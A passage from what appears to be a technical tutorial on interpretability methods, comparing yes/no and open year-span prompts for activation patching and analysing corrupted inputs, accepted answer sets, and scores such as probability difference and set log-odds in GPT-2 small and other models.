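The results favour the boundary checks. These appear around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later layers copy them to the last position. Even on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-check account had an agreement of 0.71, which suggests that the model was using much the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right output. The low scores for the midpoint and the range are weaker evidence, because the search could miss a variable stored in a strongly non-linear way, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

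They also changed the answer words from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". Directions learned on the first pair still worked on the second, with agreement of 0.83 against a task accuracy of 0.84. Agreement dropped mainly in the last few layers at the last token. In Alpaca, then, the checks are separate from the word used to give their result. This partly addresses the worry about verdicts, although both versions of the prompt still require one.

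In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) later used the two-check account to predict whether a model's answer is right when the prompt changes in an irrelevant way, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars. Their method takes the variable's activation from the new prompt, inserts it into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly, and measures how reliably this reproduces the model's answer to the new prompt. If it does so reliably, the answer probably came from the usual mechanism. Across five tasks, including the price question, the method improved the average score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. They took the account from the literature and did not retest it against its rivals.

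### How a leaning towards "Yes" enters the score

With only two possible answers, a method can score well by pushing the model towards one of them. Wu and colleagues ran their search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. The best directions it found in the first layer still reached 69 per cent agreement, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 66 per cent. In the cases near that level, the swap raised the probability of both "yes" and "no" without distinguishing between them. The directions failed completely on new prompts and on a second random model, which is why the transfer tests on Alpaca matter so much to the result.

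Ordinary patching has a related weakness. Suppose the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The midpoint is 1, so the model leans towards "Yes" by 1, but this constant bias cancels out of the normalised effect. Now suppose a patch raises the difference by 1.5 whatever it inserts, perhaps because mixing the two runs weakens a later component that lowers the "Yes" logit. The patch scores 1.5/6, or 0.25, which is more than head 7 scored in Qwen2.5-3B.

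The clean answer in Bhardia and colleagues' pairs is always "Yes", so averaging over more pairs would not help. High accuracy shows only that any leaning is too weak to change many final answers. Nothing suggests that this effect explains the Qwen heads' scores, but the design can't rule it out. Reversing half the pairs so that their clean answer is "No" would rule it out, because the same patch would score −0.25 in those pairs and the average would be zero.

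### Offering two candidates

The prompt can offer a choice between two years, so that the answer is still a number. In "The war began in 1760 and ended in either 1755 or 1765, so it ended in 17", the right token is 65 and the wrong one is 55. But the researcher still needs a corrupted prompt for which 55 is right and 65 is wrong, and changing the start year can't produce one, as with the open prompt. The corrupted prompt would have to ask for an earlier year, which changes the relation being tested.

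Lettered options avoid this. Swapping 1755 and 1765 between options A and B changes the right letter without changing the war. However, the model must take the extra step of connecting the year it has chosen to a letter.

Patching easily finds the step where the model chooses a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) patched between versions of multiple-choice questions that had the right answer under different letters. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, the state after layer 24 at the last token determined the letter, largely through a single attention head. The important layers were mostly the same whether the model was answering a hard question or copying a colour stated in the prompt. Patching on a lettered question about years would therefore probably point to the same layers, and a researcher might mistake the head that chooses the letter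 for one that compares years.

The choice of letters also affects the results. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo settled on the right letter only at layer 29. Before that, it gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not options. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had an early bias towards "A". When Wiegreffe and colleagues measured accuracy, they placed the right answer under each letter in turn, so a model that always chose "A" would score 25 per cent.

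A model can also fail a recast question because of the question's format. Every model in that study could copy a colour from the prompt as a word, but some did poorly when they had to give the colour's letter. The Olmo 7B base model's accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to nearly 100 per cent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

### Verb agreement, pooled and binary

A milder recasting keeps the task but accepts fewer answers. After "The song the ministers admire", any singular verb agrees with the subject, so many verbs are correct. *Beyond Patching* includes two versions of subject–verb agreement. The pooled version sums probabilities over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verb forms, and the binary version compares only "is" with "are".

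A single pair works here, unlike for years, because "is" agrees only with "The author" and "are" only with "The authors". The model still continues a sentence with a verb, so the binary version does not require a new kind of output.

GPT-2 small seems to use much the same parts for both versions. The researchers compared the directions in which the model's gradients vary on three agreement tasks, and the pooled and binary versions were the most similar pair. When they restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with five components important for agreement, the logit difference rose by 1.05 on the pooled task and 1.06 on the binary one.

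That is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of dropping the other verbs. The binary version also leaves out sentences with a distracting noun, such as "ministers" above, so it is easier as well as narrower. Both versions come from the same source and use the same paraphrase frames, such as "The novel records that", which could make them look more alike. A cleaner test would use one set of sentences and score every patch both ways.

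### A verdict is a different output from a year

The prompt "Is 1765 > 1760?" contains both numbers, and the model has to compare them and answer "Yes" or "No". The war prompt contains only the start year, and the model has to make 39 later years more likely than the rest. It could do this without representing that one number is greater than another. For example, the start year could activate neurons that directly make the later years more likely, as a late MLP layer does in GPT-2 small. Neurons like these might have no effect in the yes/no task, and the Qwen heads that lead to "Yes" and "No" might not affect the answer to the war prompt.

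The rewritten question can change the comparison too. If the four-digit numbers are drawn evenly from 1000 to 9999, their first digits differ in eight of nine cases, and the first digit then determines the answer. A model that compared only the first digits and guessed when they matched would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The six models do better than that, so they use more than the first digit, but an average over such pairs mostly reflects the first digit. Bhardia and colleagues found that patching the first digits had a measurable effect. In the war prompt the century is fixed, so only the last two digits matter. Drawing both numbers from one century would remove this difference between the rewritten question and the war prompt.

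Recasting is therefore the better choice for studying how a model judges two given numbers. The score is simple, and methods like Wu and colleagues' can test particular intermediate variables. It is a poor choice for explaining how the model completes statements with valid values, because the recast prompt no longer elicits that behaviour. The open prompt is better for that purpose, although it is harder to score.

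### Running both formats in one model

The existing results differ in both model and prompt format, so either could explain the contrast between them. Researchers using the war prompt identified late MLP layers in GPT-2 small, while those using the yes/no prompt identified one or two attention heads in Qwen. Bhardia and colleagues' results show that the model can matter, since Llama and Gemma differed from Qwen on identical questions. A resemblance between GPT-2 and Qwen would also be inconclusive, because two models can have similar-looking heads while each uses separate machinery for the two formats.

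A researcher could settle the matter by running both formats in one model that handles both. Qwen2.5-3B is a natural candidate if it also gives later years on the war prompt. GPT-2 small is less promising because Wiegreffe and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-2 models are biased towards "A" on multiple-choice questions.

The prompts should use the same numbers, so "Is 1765 > 1760? Answer:" would be paired with the prompt about the war that began in 1760. A third prompt, "The war began in 1760. Could it have ended in 1765? Answer:", would show whether any difference comes from the wording or from the kind of answer. The researcher would rank the components on each format, patching in the same direction each time, and measure how much the rankings overlap between formats. Because a low overlap could be noise, the researcher would compare it with the overlap between two halves of the prompts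 in one format.

Overlap alone does not establish a shared comparison mechanism, because some components help with almost every task. *Beyond Patching* identified nine components in GPT-2 small whose directions raised the logit difference on all twelve of the paper's tasks. The decisive test is to disable the components found with the yes/no question, by inserting their activations from corrupted runs, and measure the total probability of later years on the war prompt. The reverse test would disable the components found with the war prompt and measure the yes/no answers. If the formats share a comparison mechanism, disabling either set of components should impair answers in the other format while leaving an unrelated task, such as naming capitals, mostly intact. If disabling the yes/no components impairs only the yes/no answers, those components produce the verdict and the model completes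 the war prompt some other way.

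## Choosing the prompts, the corrupted inputs and the set of accepted answers

An open prompt takes more preparation than a yes/no question because the researcher has to decide which answers to accept before running the model. The year-span task that Hanna and colleagues built for GPT-2 small illustrates the steps well, and later studies have reused it.

They suggest that in any such task, each prompt should have a clearly delimited set of right and wrong answers, and the model should be able to do the task and answer in a single prediction. The wording should also steer the model towards one of these answers, so that little probability goes to words that are neither right nor wrong.

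### Filling the template

The template is "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the start year. The prompt supplies the century, so the model only has to predict two digits, and each candidate from 00 to 99 is one token. When the team removed the final XX, valid continuations still received 94 per cent of the probability that GPT-2 small gave to its top 100 tokens, but they mixed century tokens with whole years, which makes the accepted set awkward to define.

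The 120 nouns come from FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the situations they describe. They all name things that can last, from "trip" and "coma" to "reign" and "dynasty". Using many nouns makes the results depend less on what the model has learned about wars. The centuries run from 11 to 17 and the start years from 02 to 98. Seven centuries of 97 start years give at most 679 valid years, but the paper mentions 768 between 1000 and 1899 for the main evaluation, so anyone rebuilding the dataset should record the range they used.

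Hanna and colleagues removed from the pool all years that GPT-2's tokeniser encodes as a single token, including multiples of 100. The tokeniser gives frequent strings their own token, so "1700" is one token, while "1732" is split into "17" and "32". After "to the year 17", the model could still output "00", but those two tokens would never appear together in ordinary text. A low probability for "00" might therefore reflect the tokeniser rather than how the model compares years.

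They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one accepted and one rejected candidate. If the war began in 1799, no two-digit completion would give a later year. The score could then measure only how much probability the model gives to years in general, and no patch could appear to restore the comparison.

### What setting the start year to 01 does

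For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues replace the last two digits of the start year with 01, so 1760 becomes 1701. If a component normally raises the probability of years after 60, giving it input from the corrupted prompt should make it raise the probability of all years after 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

Every correct answer for 1760 is also correct for 1701, so the corruption loosens the constraint without reversing it. The accepted set grows from 39 years to 98. *Beyond Patching* uses the same corruption and also describes it as removing the lower bound. In the invented example, 05 and 55 are accepted only after the corruption, while 61, 65 and 70 are accepted both before and after it.

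A patch can therefore show that a component helps to keep the years up to 60 out of the answer, but not that it would keep 61 out if 61 became wrong, because the corrupted prompt never makes 61 wrong.

The strength of the corruption also varies with the start year. Changing 60 to 01 makes 59 more years acceptable, and changing 98 to 01 adds 97, but changing 02 to 01 adds only the year 02. For low start years, the clean and corrupted scores will probably be close together, making the denominator of the normalised effect small and unreliable.

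GPT-2 small also treats 01 unusually. The attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the prompt attend to it rather weakly when it is 01, and the model favours later years less strongly. When Hanna and colleagues tested this by giving corrupted input only to the parts of these heads that determine where they attend, performance fell by 15 per cent. An effect measured with the 01 prompt can therefore combine a change in the year with a change in how strongly the heads attend to it.

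By their own advice, a corrupted prompt should differ from the original by only one or two tokens, belong to the same sort of task and have a distinct correct answer. The 01 prompt meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third.

### Using another start year

An ordinary start year would avoid the peculiarities of 01, but it matters whether that year is earlier or later than the one in the clean prompt. For a clean prompt about 1760, the possibilities are as follows.

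| Corrupted start year | Years it accepts | Difference from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 02 to 99 | 02 to 60 become accepted |
| 30 | 31 to 99 | 31 to 60 become accepted |
| 80 | 81 to 99 | 61 to 80 become rejected |

If the corrupted prompt's start year ends in 80, a model that does the task perfectly gives only years above 80, all of which are also correct for 1760. The score for the clean prompt's answers therefore does not fall, and a patch has nothing to restore. A researcher who uses a later start year has to score the years from 61 to 80 separately, since only those change from correct to incorrect.

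A corrupted input with an earlier start year works with the usual accepted set if the gap is large enough. If the original start year is 1760 and the corrupted one is 1755, many of the years that GPT-2 small favours would still fall after 1760. A gap of 20 years or more should avoid this, but original start years near the bottom of the range are too early to allow one.

Drawing the replacement at random would mix all these cases. Random replacement is sensible for arithmetic, where Zhang and Nanda replaced the two numbers in a sum with others drawn from the same range, because a sum has one right answer and new numbers usually change it. But for years, about half of the random replacements would be later than the original and leave the score almost unchanged.

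### Using noise

Zhang and Nanda compared the 01 replacement with random noise on 300 year-span prompts in GPT-2 small. They added the noise to the embedding of the two-digit start year. They then patched each attention head's clean output into the corrupted run and listed the heads whose effects stood out. In the list below, 9.1 means head 1 in layer 9, counting from zero. All the effects are positive.

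| Score | Start year set to 01 | Noise on the start year |
|---|---|---|
| Summed probability of later years | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| Summed logits of later years minus earlier years | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as extremely noisy, with mostly different heads from those found with 01 and little agreement with earlier work. The lists of heads only partly support this. Under summed probability, five of the seven heads found with noise belong to the seven-head circuit that Hanna and colleagues reported, compared with three of the heads found with 01. But Hanna and colleagues found that circuit using the 01 corruption, so matching it is weak evidence for either method.

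The noise results are unstable, which is the better reason for caution. With noise, head 6.1 has a positive effect under summed probability and a negative one under summed logits. No head changes sign this way with the 01 replacement. The noise plots also show effects scattered across many heads. A noised prompt has no start year and so no set of accepted answers, which makes it hard to say what the corrupted run should have answered. Replacing the year with another one is therefore the safer default.

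Tokens other than the start year can also be worth changing. In the John-and-Mary task, Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the right name, while corrupting the two names in the first clause revealed all three with nearly every score. In the year prompt, replacing "war" with "dynasty" leaves the set of accepted answers unchanged but may change how long an event the model predicts, so patching between those prompts should point to components that handle duration.

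### The baseline moves with the size of the accepted set

The start year determines how many answers are right, and this affects the score even for a model that ignores the prompt. Suppose a model gives every year from 00 to 99 the same probability. For start year $s$, it has $99 - s$ accepted years and $s + 1$ rejected ones. Its probability difference, which is the accepted set's probability minus that of the rejected candidates, is

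$$\frac{(99 - s) - (s + 1)}{100} = \frac{98 - 2s}{100}.$$

A uniform guess scores +0.94 for start year 02, −0.22 for 60 and −0.98 for 98. A score of 0.90 is therefore worse than uniform guessing on prompts that start in 02, but excellent on prompts that start in 98.

The candidate list also affects the score. In the invented example, three of the five candidates are correct, so a uniform guess scores 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 instead of −0.22.

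If all start years from 02 to 98 are equally common, the uniform baseline averages −0.02, so set size does not explain the average of 0.817 that Hanna and colleagues report for GPT-2 small. But an average doesn't show whether a model does well only where most answers are right. Researchers should therefore report the score for each start year, or at least for bands of start years, next to the uniform baseline. This is easier with a balanced dataset, such as the five prompts per start year that Hanna and colleagues used for their patching experiments.

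Uniform guessing is a crude baseline because real models give more probability to some years whatever the prompt. A model that always answered 99 would score +1 for every start year without comparing anything. A second baseline can detect this by averaging the model's output over all start years and scoring that one distribution against each accepted set. A model that uses the start year should beat this baseline, while one that always answers 99 would only match it.

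### Removing constraints makes more answers right

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026), a study of image-reading models, shows how much the size of the accepted set can matter. The researchers gave models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. When the grid had eight cards, the model had to choose three items that met every constraint. The researchers checked every possible choice by computer and kept only puzzles with one valid solution.

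They then removed some of the constraints to see which ones caused the errors. One version kept only the cost and weight limits (numerical), another only the rules about colour and type (categorical), and another only the rule that the items be compatible. The scoring accepted any choice that met the remaining constraints. There are 56 ways to choose three items from eight, so the success rate of random picking is the average number of valid choices divided by 56. The last column shows the range across four models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

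| Constraints kept | Average number of valid choices | Random picking | Models' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.8% | 6.00–14.25% |
| Compatibility | 3.36 | 6.0% | 11.75–48.00% |
| Numerical | 14.87 | 26.6% | 37.25–55.75% |
| Categorical | 36.31 | 64.8% | 90.25–95.75% |

Success rates rise with the number of valid choices, so Dai and colleagues warn that the higher rates may reflect an easier criterion rather than better reasoning.

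A simple correction subtracts the success rate of random picking from the model's rate, then divides by the largest possible gain over random picking. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the raw success rates are 95.25 per cent with categorical constraints, 49.50 with numerical, 29.75 with compatibility and 13.25 with all three. After the correction they become 0.86, 0.31, 0.25 and 0.12. The order of difficulty stays the same, but the gap between numerical and compatibility constraints shrinks from about 0.20 to 0.06.

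In the extreme case, the two-card version of the puzzle, the model has to choose two items out of two, so only one choice exists. The models succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time whichever constraints applied. This shows that they can follow the answer format, but not that they can apply a constraint.

In the same study, Dai and colleagues also used a corruption that leaves the set of accepted answers unchanged. They made one wrong item look attractive by giving it a low cost and the required colour, but kept it incompatible with the others. They confirmed by computer that the valid solution had not changed, and patched only pairs where the model answered the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. This selection leaves a small and unusual sample. With eight cards, Gemma-3-4B produced only six suitable pairs. The results also describe how a model recovers from a distractor,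 which may involve different components from those that apply the constraints.

### Deciding borderline answers

It is not obvious whether the start year itself should be an accepted answer. A war can begin and end in 1760, although "lasted from the year 1760 to the year 1760" is odd English. Hanna and colleagues count the start year as wrong in their main scores, but accept it in the test where the model also has to supply the century. Zhang and Nanda leave it out of their logit score, comparing only later years with earlier ones.

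Counting the start year as a wrong answer can affect which components look helpful. In GPT-2 small, the heads that pass the start year along raise that year's logit more than any other token's. This direct effect then lowers the score, even though later layers depend on the information. Leaving the start year out of the score avoids this problem. A researcher who prefers to count it as wrong can compute the score both ways and check that the ranking of components stays the same.

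The strict rule also accepts valid but implausible years, such as 99 for a trip that began in 1702. Excluding them would require a maximum duration, and no single maximum suits both "coma" and "dynasty". A maximum would also build the duration preference back into the score. It is better to accept every later year and report separately how much of the accepted probability falls within, say, 20 years of the start.

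The accepted set is harder to define for facts, because no rule generates it and reference lists omit correct answers, as the song and film lists did. The researcher can sort the candidates for "One city in France is" into three groups, rather than counting every unlisted word as wrong: places known to be in France, places known to be elsewhere, and undecided names. Suppose a patched run gives these groups probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The probability difference is 0.30 if the undecided names are left out, 0.00 if they count as wrong and 0.60 if they count as right. If the ranking of components depends on this choice, the list is too incomplete to support the ranking.

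The most efficient way to improve the list of accepted answers is to check the names whose correctness is still undecided, starting with those that receive the most probability in each of the clean, corrupted and patched runs. Looking only at the clean run would miss true answers that become likely after a patch. The list should also include alternative spellings and a date, since citizenships and office-holders change. Names that span several tokens need separate treatment.

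### The price version and the paraphrases

A test built on one template may find components that respond to its wording. One precaution is to test the same comparison on a different subject. Hanna and colleagues tried "The price of that [noun] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", with 20 goods such as "necklace", "painting" and "fridge". GPT-2 small again favoured higher numbers, with a probability difference of at least 0.69. When the researchers disabled every connection outside the circuit they had found using prompts about years, the model kept 88.9 per cent of its performance on prices.

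Prices have no duration, so a component that matters equally for both tasks is less likely to be one that limits the predicted length of events. The two templates still share "from" and "to" and the same pattern of digits, so using both can't show whether the component makes a general comparison or relies on a pattern tied to that format.

*Beyond Patching* includes both versions among its twelve tasks. It found that the model's gradients were so similar on the two that these tasks formed their own group. It also restricted the residual stream to directions associated mainly with heads 9.1 and 10.7. This raised the logit difference by 0.32 for years and 0.40 for prices, so the two heads clearly help with both comparisons. The paper's text reports no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but its results show significant drops on four of them, including one of 0.50 on the John-and-Mary task.

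The other precaution is to vary the wording. *Beyond Patching* ranks components by gradients averaged over five paraphrases of each prompt. For the year task these include "The [noun] ran from the year 1760 until the year 17" and "Beginning in the year 1760, the [noun] continued until the year 17". The language model Claude drafted the templates, and the researchers edited or rejected them after checking their fluency and meaning. A script then tested every pair of clean and corrupted paraphrases against five conditions:

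- The clean paraphrase ends with the same token as the original prompt.
- The critical item, here the start year, appears as often as it did in the original.
- The clean and corrupted versions differ only where the original pair did, and in the same way.
- The added wording contains nothing that gives away the answer.
- It introduces no new source, such as a journalist or an archive.

The year and price templates contain no digits of their own, so a stray number can't suggest an answer.

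The wording still mattered despite these precautions. The paper measures how much the gradients differ between paraphrases of one prompt, relative to how much they differ between prompts. This ratio was 0.34 for years and 0.53 for prices, so the price results depend more on the phrasing.

The five conditions also concern only the text. "The plan was conducted from the year 1760 to the year 17" reads well enough, but the same wording sounds strange with "dynasty" or "coma" in place of "plan". A tester should therefore run the unpatched model on each paraphrase and compare its scores for each start year with those for the original prompt. If the model no longer favours later years under some wording, a tester will learn little from patching that version about how the model compares years.

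## Scoring the probability of the whole accepted set

The simplest score is the total probability of the accepted set, $P(S)$, regardless of how it is divided among the accepted years. Two other scores also account for the wrong answers. Let $R$ be the set of rejected candidates, which for the war that began in 1760 means the two-digit years from 00 to 60.

Hanna and colleagues scored GPT-2 small with the probability difference:

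$$D = P(S) - P(R) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i - \sum_{i \in R} p_i$$

It ranges from −1, when all the probability is on wrong years, to 1, when it is all on right ones. The set log-odds compares the same two totals as a ratio:

$$L = \log \frac{P(S)}{P(R)} = \log \sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i} - \log \sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i}$$

The second form holds because the softmax divides every token's term by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. $L$ is 0 when right and wrong years are equally likely, and it has no upper or lower limit. If $S$ contains only "Paris" and $R$ only "Rome", each sum has a single term and $L$ becomes $z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$, the ordinary logit difference. Set log-odds therefore extends logit difference to many right answers.

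### The running example again

The table below applies these scores to the invented example with five candidate years, along with two alternatives explained later in the section.

| Score | Clean | Corrupted | Patch A | Patch B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Set log-odds | 2.94 | −1.39 | 2.20 | −1.39 | 0.83 | 0 |
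| Averaged logits | 2.46 | −1.70 | 1.62 | −2.58 | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| Is the top token accepted? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Measured by the probability of 65 alone, patch A had an effect of 0 and patch B an effect of 0.23. Probability difference and set log-odds both give patch A a nonzero effect and patch B an effect of exactly zero, because B leaves $P(S)$ and $P(R)$ unchanged. Neither score can therefore show that B strengthened the model's preference for 65 over the other correct years, and neither would reveal that a model always answered 99.

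In this example the five candidates hold all the probability, so $P(R) = 1 - P(S)$ and one score is a function of the other:

$$D = \tanh(L/2)$$

$D$ rises whenever $L$ rises, so on a single prompt the two scores rank patches in the same order and differ only in the spacing between them. The choice of score matters when a researcher averages over prompts.

Suppose one patch raises $P(S)$ from 0.50 to 0.80 on a first prompt and does nothing on a second. Another patch does nothing on the first prompt and raises $P(S)$ from 0.02 to 0.20 on the second. Averaged over the two prompts, the probability difference is 0.15 for the first patch and 0.09 for the second. The order reverses for set log-odds, which the first patch raises by an average of 0.69 and the second by 1.25. Both rankings are valid because probability difference reflects how often a sampled answer would be right, while set log-odds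 is closer to what the components add to the logits.

The two scores differ most when the model is nearly certain. Raising $P(S)$ from 0.50 to 0.54 or from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.08 to the probability difference, but adds 0.16 and 1.65 respectively to the set log-odds. This sensitivity is useful up to a point. Raising $P(S)$ from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.30 to the log-odds, although the model's answers hardly change, and a few prompts like that can dominate an average.

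The same property affects results above 1. In the running example, no patch can have a normalised effect above 1.07 on probability difference, because the probability difference itself cannot exceed 1. A patch that brought $P(S)$ to 0.99 would get 1.38 on set log-odds. Effects above 1 do occur, since some components work against the right answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the whole model's, and the same is true of the set scores. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to recover the full behaviour, which they call an unsolved problem. An effect of 1 on either set score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

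Rounding can also break the computation of set log-odds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that some of Pythia-160M's probabilities were exactly zero, because very small numbers round to zero even in 64-bit arithmetic. If that happened to every rejected year on a prompt, the ratio would be infinite. Computing $L$ from the logits, and subtracting the largest logit in each set before taking exponentials, avoids this.

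### How each score responds to a single logit

Raising one token's logit increases that token's probability and takes some from every other token. The softmax derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over the accepted tokens $j$ gives the derivative of $P(S)$:

$$\frac{\partial P(S)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i \in S] - P(S))$$

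The bracket $\mathbf{1}[i \in S]$ is 1 if token $i$ is accepted and 0 if not. For set log-odds, differentiating the two logarithms separately gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i / P(S) & \text{if } i \in S \\ -p_i / P(R) & \text{if } i \in R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the running example the derivatives are as follows.

| Year | $P(S)$, clean | $P(S)$, corrupted | $L$, clean | $L$, corrupted |
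|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05 | −0.019 | −0.120 | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| 55 | −0.029 | −0.040 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| 61 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 65 | 0.023 | 0.080 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Within each set, the values in every column are proportional to the years' probabilities, so the most likely years dominate both scores. In the clean run, a small change to the logit of 65 affects the scores three times as much as the same change to the logit of 61. A component that raised only the logits of years with a probability of 0.001 would barely change either score, even if those years were all correct.

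The accepted years' derivatives of $L$ add up to 1 in both runs, so a component that adds 2 to every accepted logit raises $L$ by exactly 2. Their derivatives of $P(S)$ add up to $P(S)(1 - P(S))$, which is 0.16 in the corrupted run but less than 0.05 in the clean one. That product peaks at 0.25, when right and wrong answers are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero as $P(S)$ approaches 0 or 1. The derivatives of probability difference shrink in the same way.

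A component has the same effect on the set log-odds $L$ in both runs only if it shifts the logits of all the accepted years equally. A component that adds 2 to the logit of 61 alone raises $L$ by 0.70 in the clean run and by 0.95 in the corrupted run, because 61 has a larger share of the accepted probability in the corrupted run.

### What this does to gradient-based patching

The derivatives matter because researchers often estimate the effects of patches instead of measuring them. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 connections between its components, and patching them one at a time takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate. For a score $M$ and an activation $a$, it is

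$$\text{estimated change in } M = (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \nabla_a M.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass computes this gradient for every component. By the chain rule, it contains the derivatives above, so if the score is flat at that point, all the estimates are small.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the estimate to individual connections, a method called edge attribution patching. The method ranks connections by the absolute size of the estimate and keeps the top few as the circuit. It fails wherever the score's gradient is zero, so the paper used task-specific scores rather than KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the unpatched run.

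A set's probability rarely has a gradient of exactly zero, but a small gradient can also mislead. As an extreme case, take the clean run in the running example and replace all five logits with their corrupted values. The probability difference falls by 1.50, but the estimate from the clean run's gradients is 0.39, about a quarter of the true change. The set log-odds fall by 4.33, and the estimate is 4.10, or 95 per cent of the true change. The percentages depend on the numbers in this example, but the estimate is typically less accurate for the probability difference than for the log-odds when the model starts out confident and right.

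On a single prompt, the underestimate doesn't change how components rank, because the gradient of $D$ is the gradient of $L$ multiplied by $2P(S)P(R)$, which is the same for every component. This factor varies across prompts: it is 0.48 where $P(S)$ is 0.60 and 0.095 where $P(S)$ is 0.95. The prompts that the model answers most reliably therefore count about a fifth as much as those where it is uncertain, and a circuit found this way mostly describes the uncertain cases. That may be acceptable, but it is probably not what the researcher intended.

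A common remedy is to take the gradient at many points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version of edge attribution patching that mixes the clean and corrupted input embeddings in varying proportions, computes the gradient at each mixture and averages the results. Some mixtures fall where the score is steep. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps, though not with the number of connections, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* used 200 steps for GPT-2 and Pythia. Switching to set log-odds would remove the flatness that comes from the score itself, but averaging could still help because the model's layers are also non-linear.

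### Averaging the logits

Another option skips probabilities altogether and compares the average logit in each set:

$$A = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} z_i - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} z_i$$

With one token per set, this score also equals the logit difference. Its derivative is $1/|S|$ with respect to each accepted token's logit and $-1/|R|$ with respect to each rejected token's logit, regardless of the tokens' probabilities. The score is therefore linear in the logits, unlike set log-odds. If we set aside the final normalisation layer, each component's direct contribution to the score is the dot product of its output with one fixed direction in the residual stream.

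The drawback of averaging is that it gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. Suppose 20 of the 39 accepted years have a probability of 0.0001 each, and a patch adds 1 to each of their logits. The averaged score rises by 0.51, but the total probability of the accepted set rises by only about 0.003. For the same reason, patch B has an effect of −0.21 in the running example. It lowers the logits of 61 and 70 by 1.6 each and raises that of 65 by only 0.6, so the average falls although the probability of a correct year stays the same. Averaging therefore brings back some of the confusion between validity and preference that a set score is meant to remove.

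Zhang and Nanda used sums of logits in their year-span experiment, and a summed score also depends on how many years are in each set. They left out the start year, so a war that began in 1760 has 39 accepted years and 60 rejected ones. A component that adds 1 to the logits of all two-digit numbers would change the score by 39 − 60 = −21. For a war that began in 1730, the change would be 69 − 30 = +39. The component has the same effect on the logits whatever the start year, yet it looks harmful on the first prompt and helpful on the second. These errors largely cancel when the start years are evenly spread, but they add noise. Dividing each sum by the size of its set removes them.

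When the start year was replaced with 01, Zhang and Nanda's summed logits identified two heads that summed probability missed, 6.9 and 10.4. Only 6.9 belongs to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found. Because summed logits weight all years equally, they may have revealed a real contributor that acts on unlikely years, or they may have picked up irrelevant changes. These two heads are consistent with both explanations.

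### Counting accepted top tokens

The crudest set score is whether the most probable token is in the accepted set. It improves on ordinary top-1 accuracy, which gave patch A no credit because its top year was 61 instead of 65. But it still misses any shift in probability that doesn't change whether the top token is accepted. Suppose a third patch in the running example produces probabilities of 0.30 for 05, 0.15 for 55, 0.20 each for 61 and 65, and 0.15 for 70. Right years now have 0.55 of the probability, up from 0.20, and the normalised effect is 0.47 on probability difference and 0.37 on set log-odds. The top token is still 05, so the crudest score doesn't change.

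Checking only whether the top token is correct works less well when there are many right answers. If a model gave each of the 39 valid years a probability of 0.02, a sampled answer would be right at least 78 per cent of the time, but a single wrong year at 0.05 would be the top token and the model would be marked wrong. The score is also no use to gradient methods, because a small change in the logits almost never changes which token comes first.

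GPT-2 small has the opposite problem. Its top answer was valid on every unpatched prompt, so a noising patch can't change the score unless it displaces that answer. Counting accepted top tokens is reasonable as a final check on a finished circuit, to see whether the model still answers correctly.

### When probability leaves the numbers

So far we have assumed that the two-digit candidates hold all the probability. A real model can also continue "to the year 17" with a comma or a word, and a patch can make that more likely. The researcher has to decide whether to compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary or only over the candidates.

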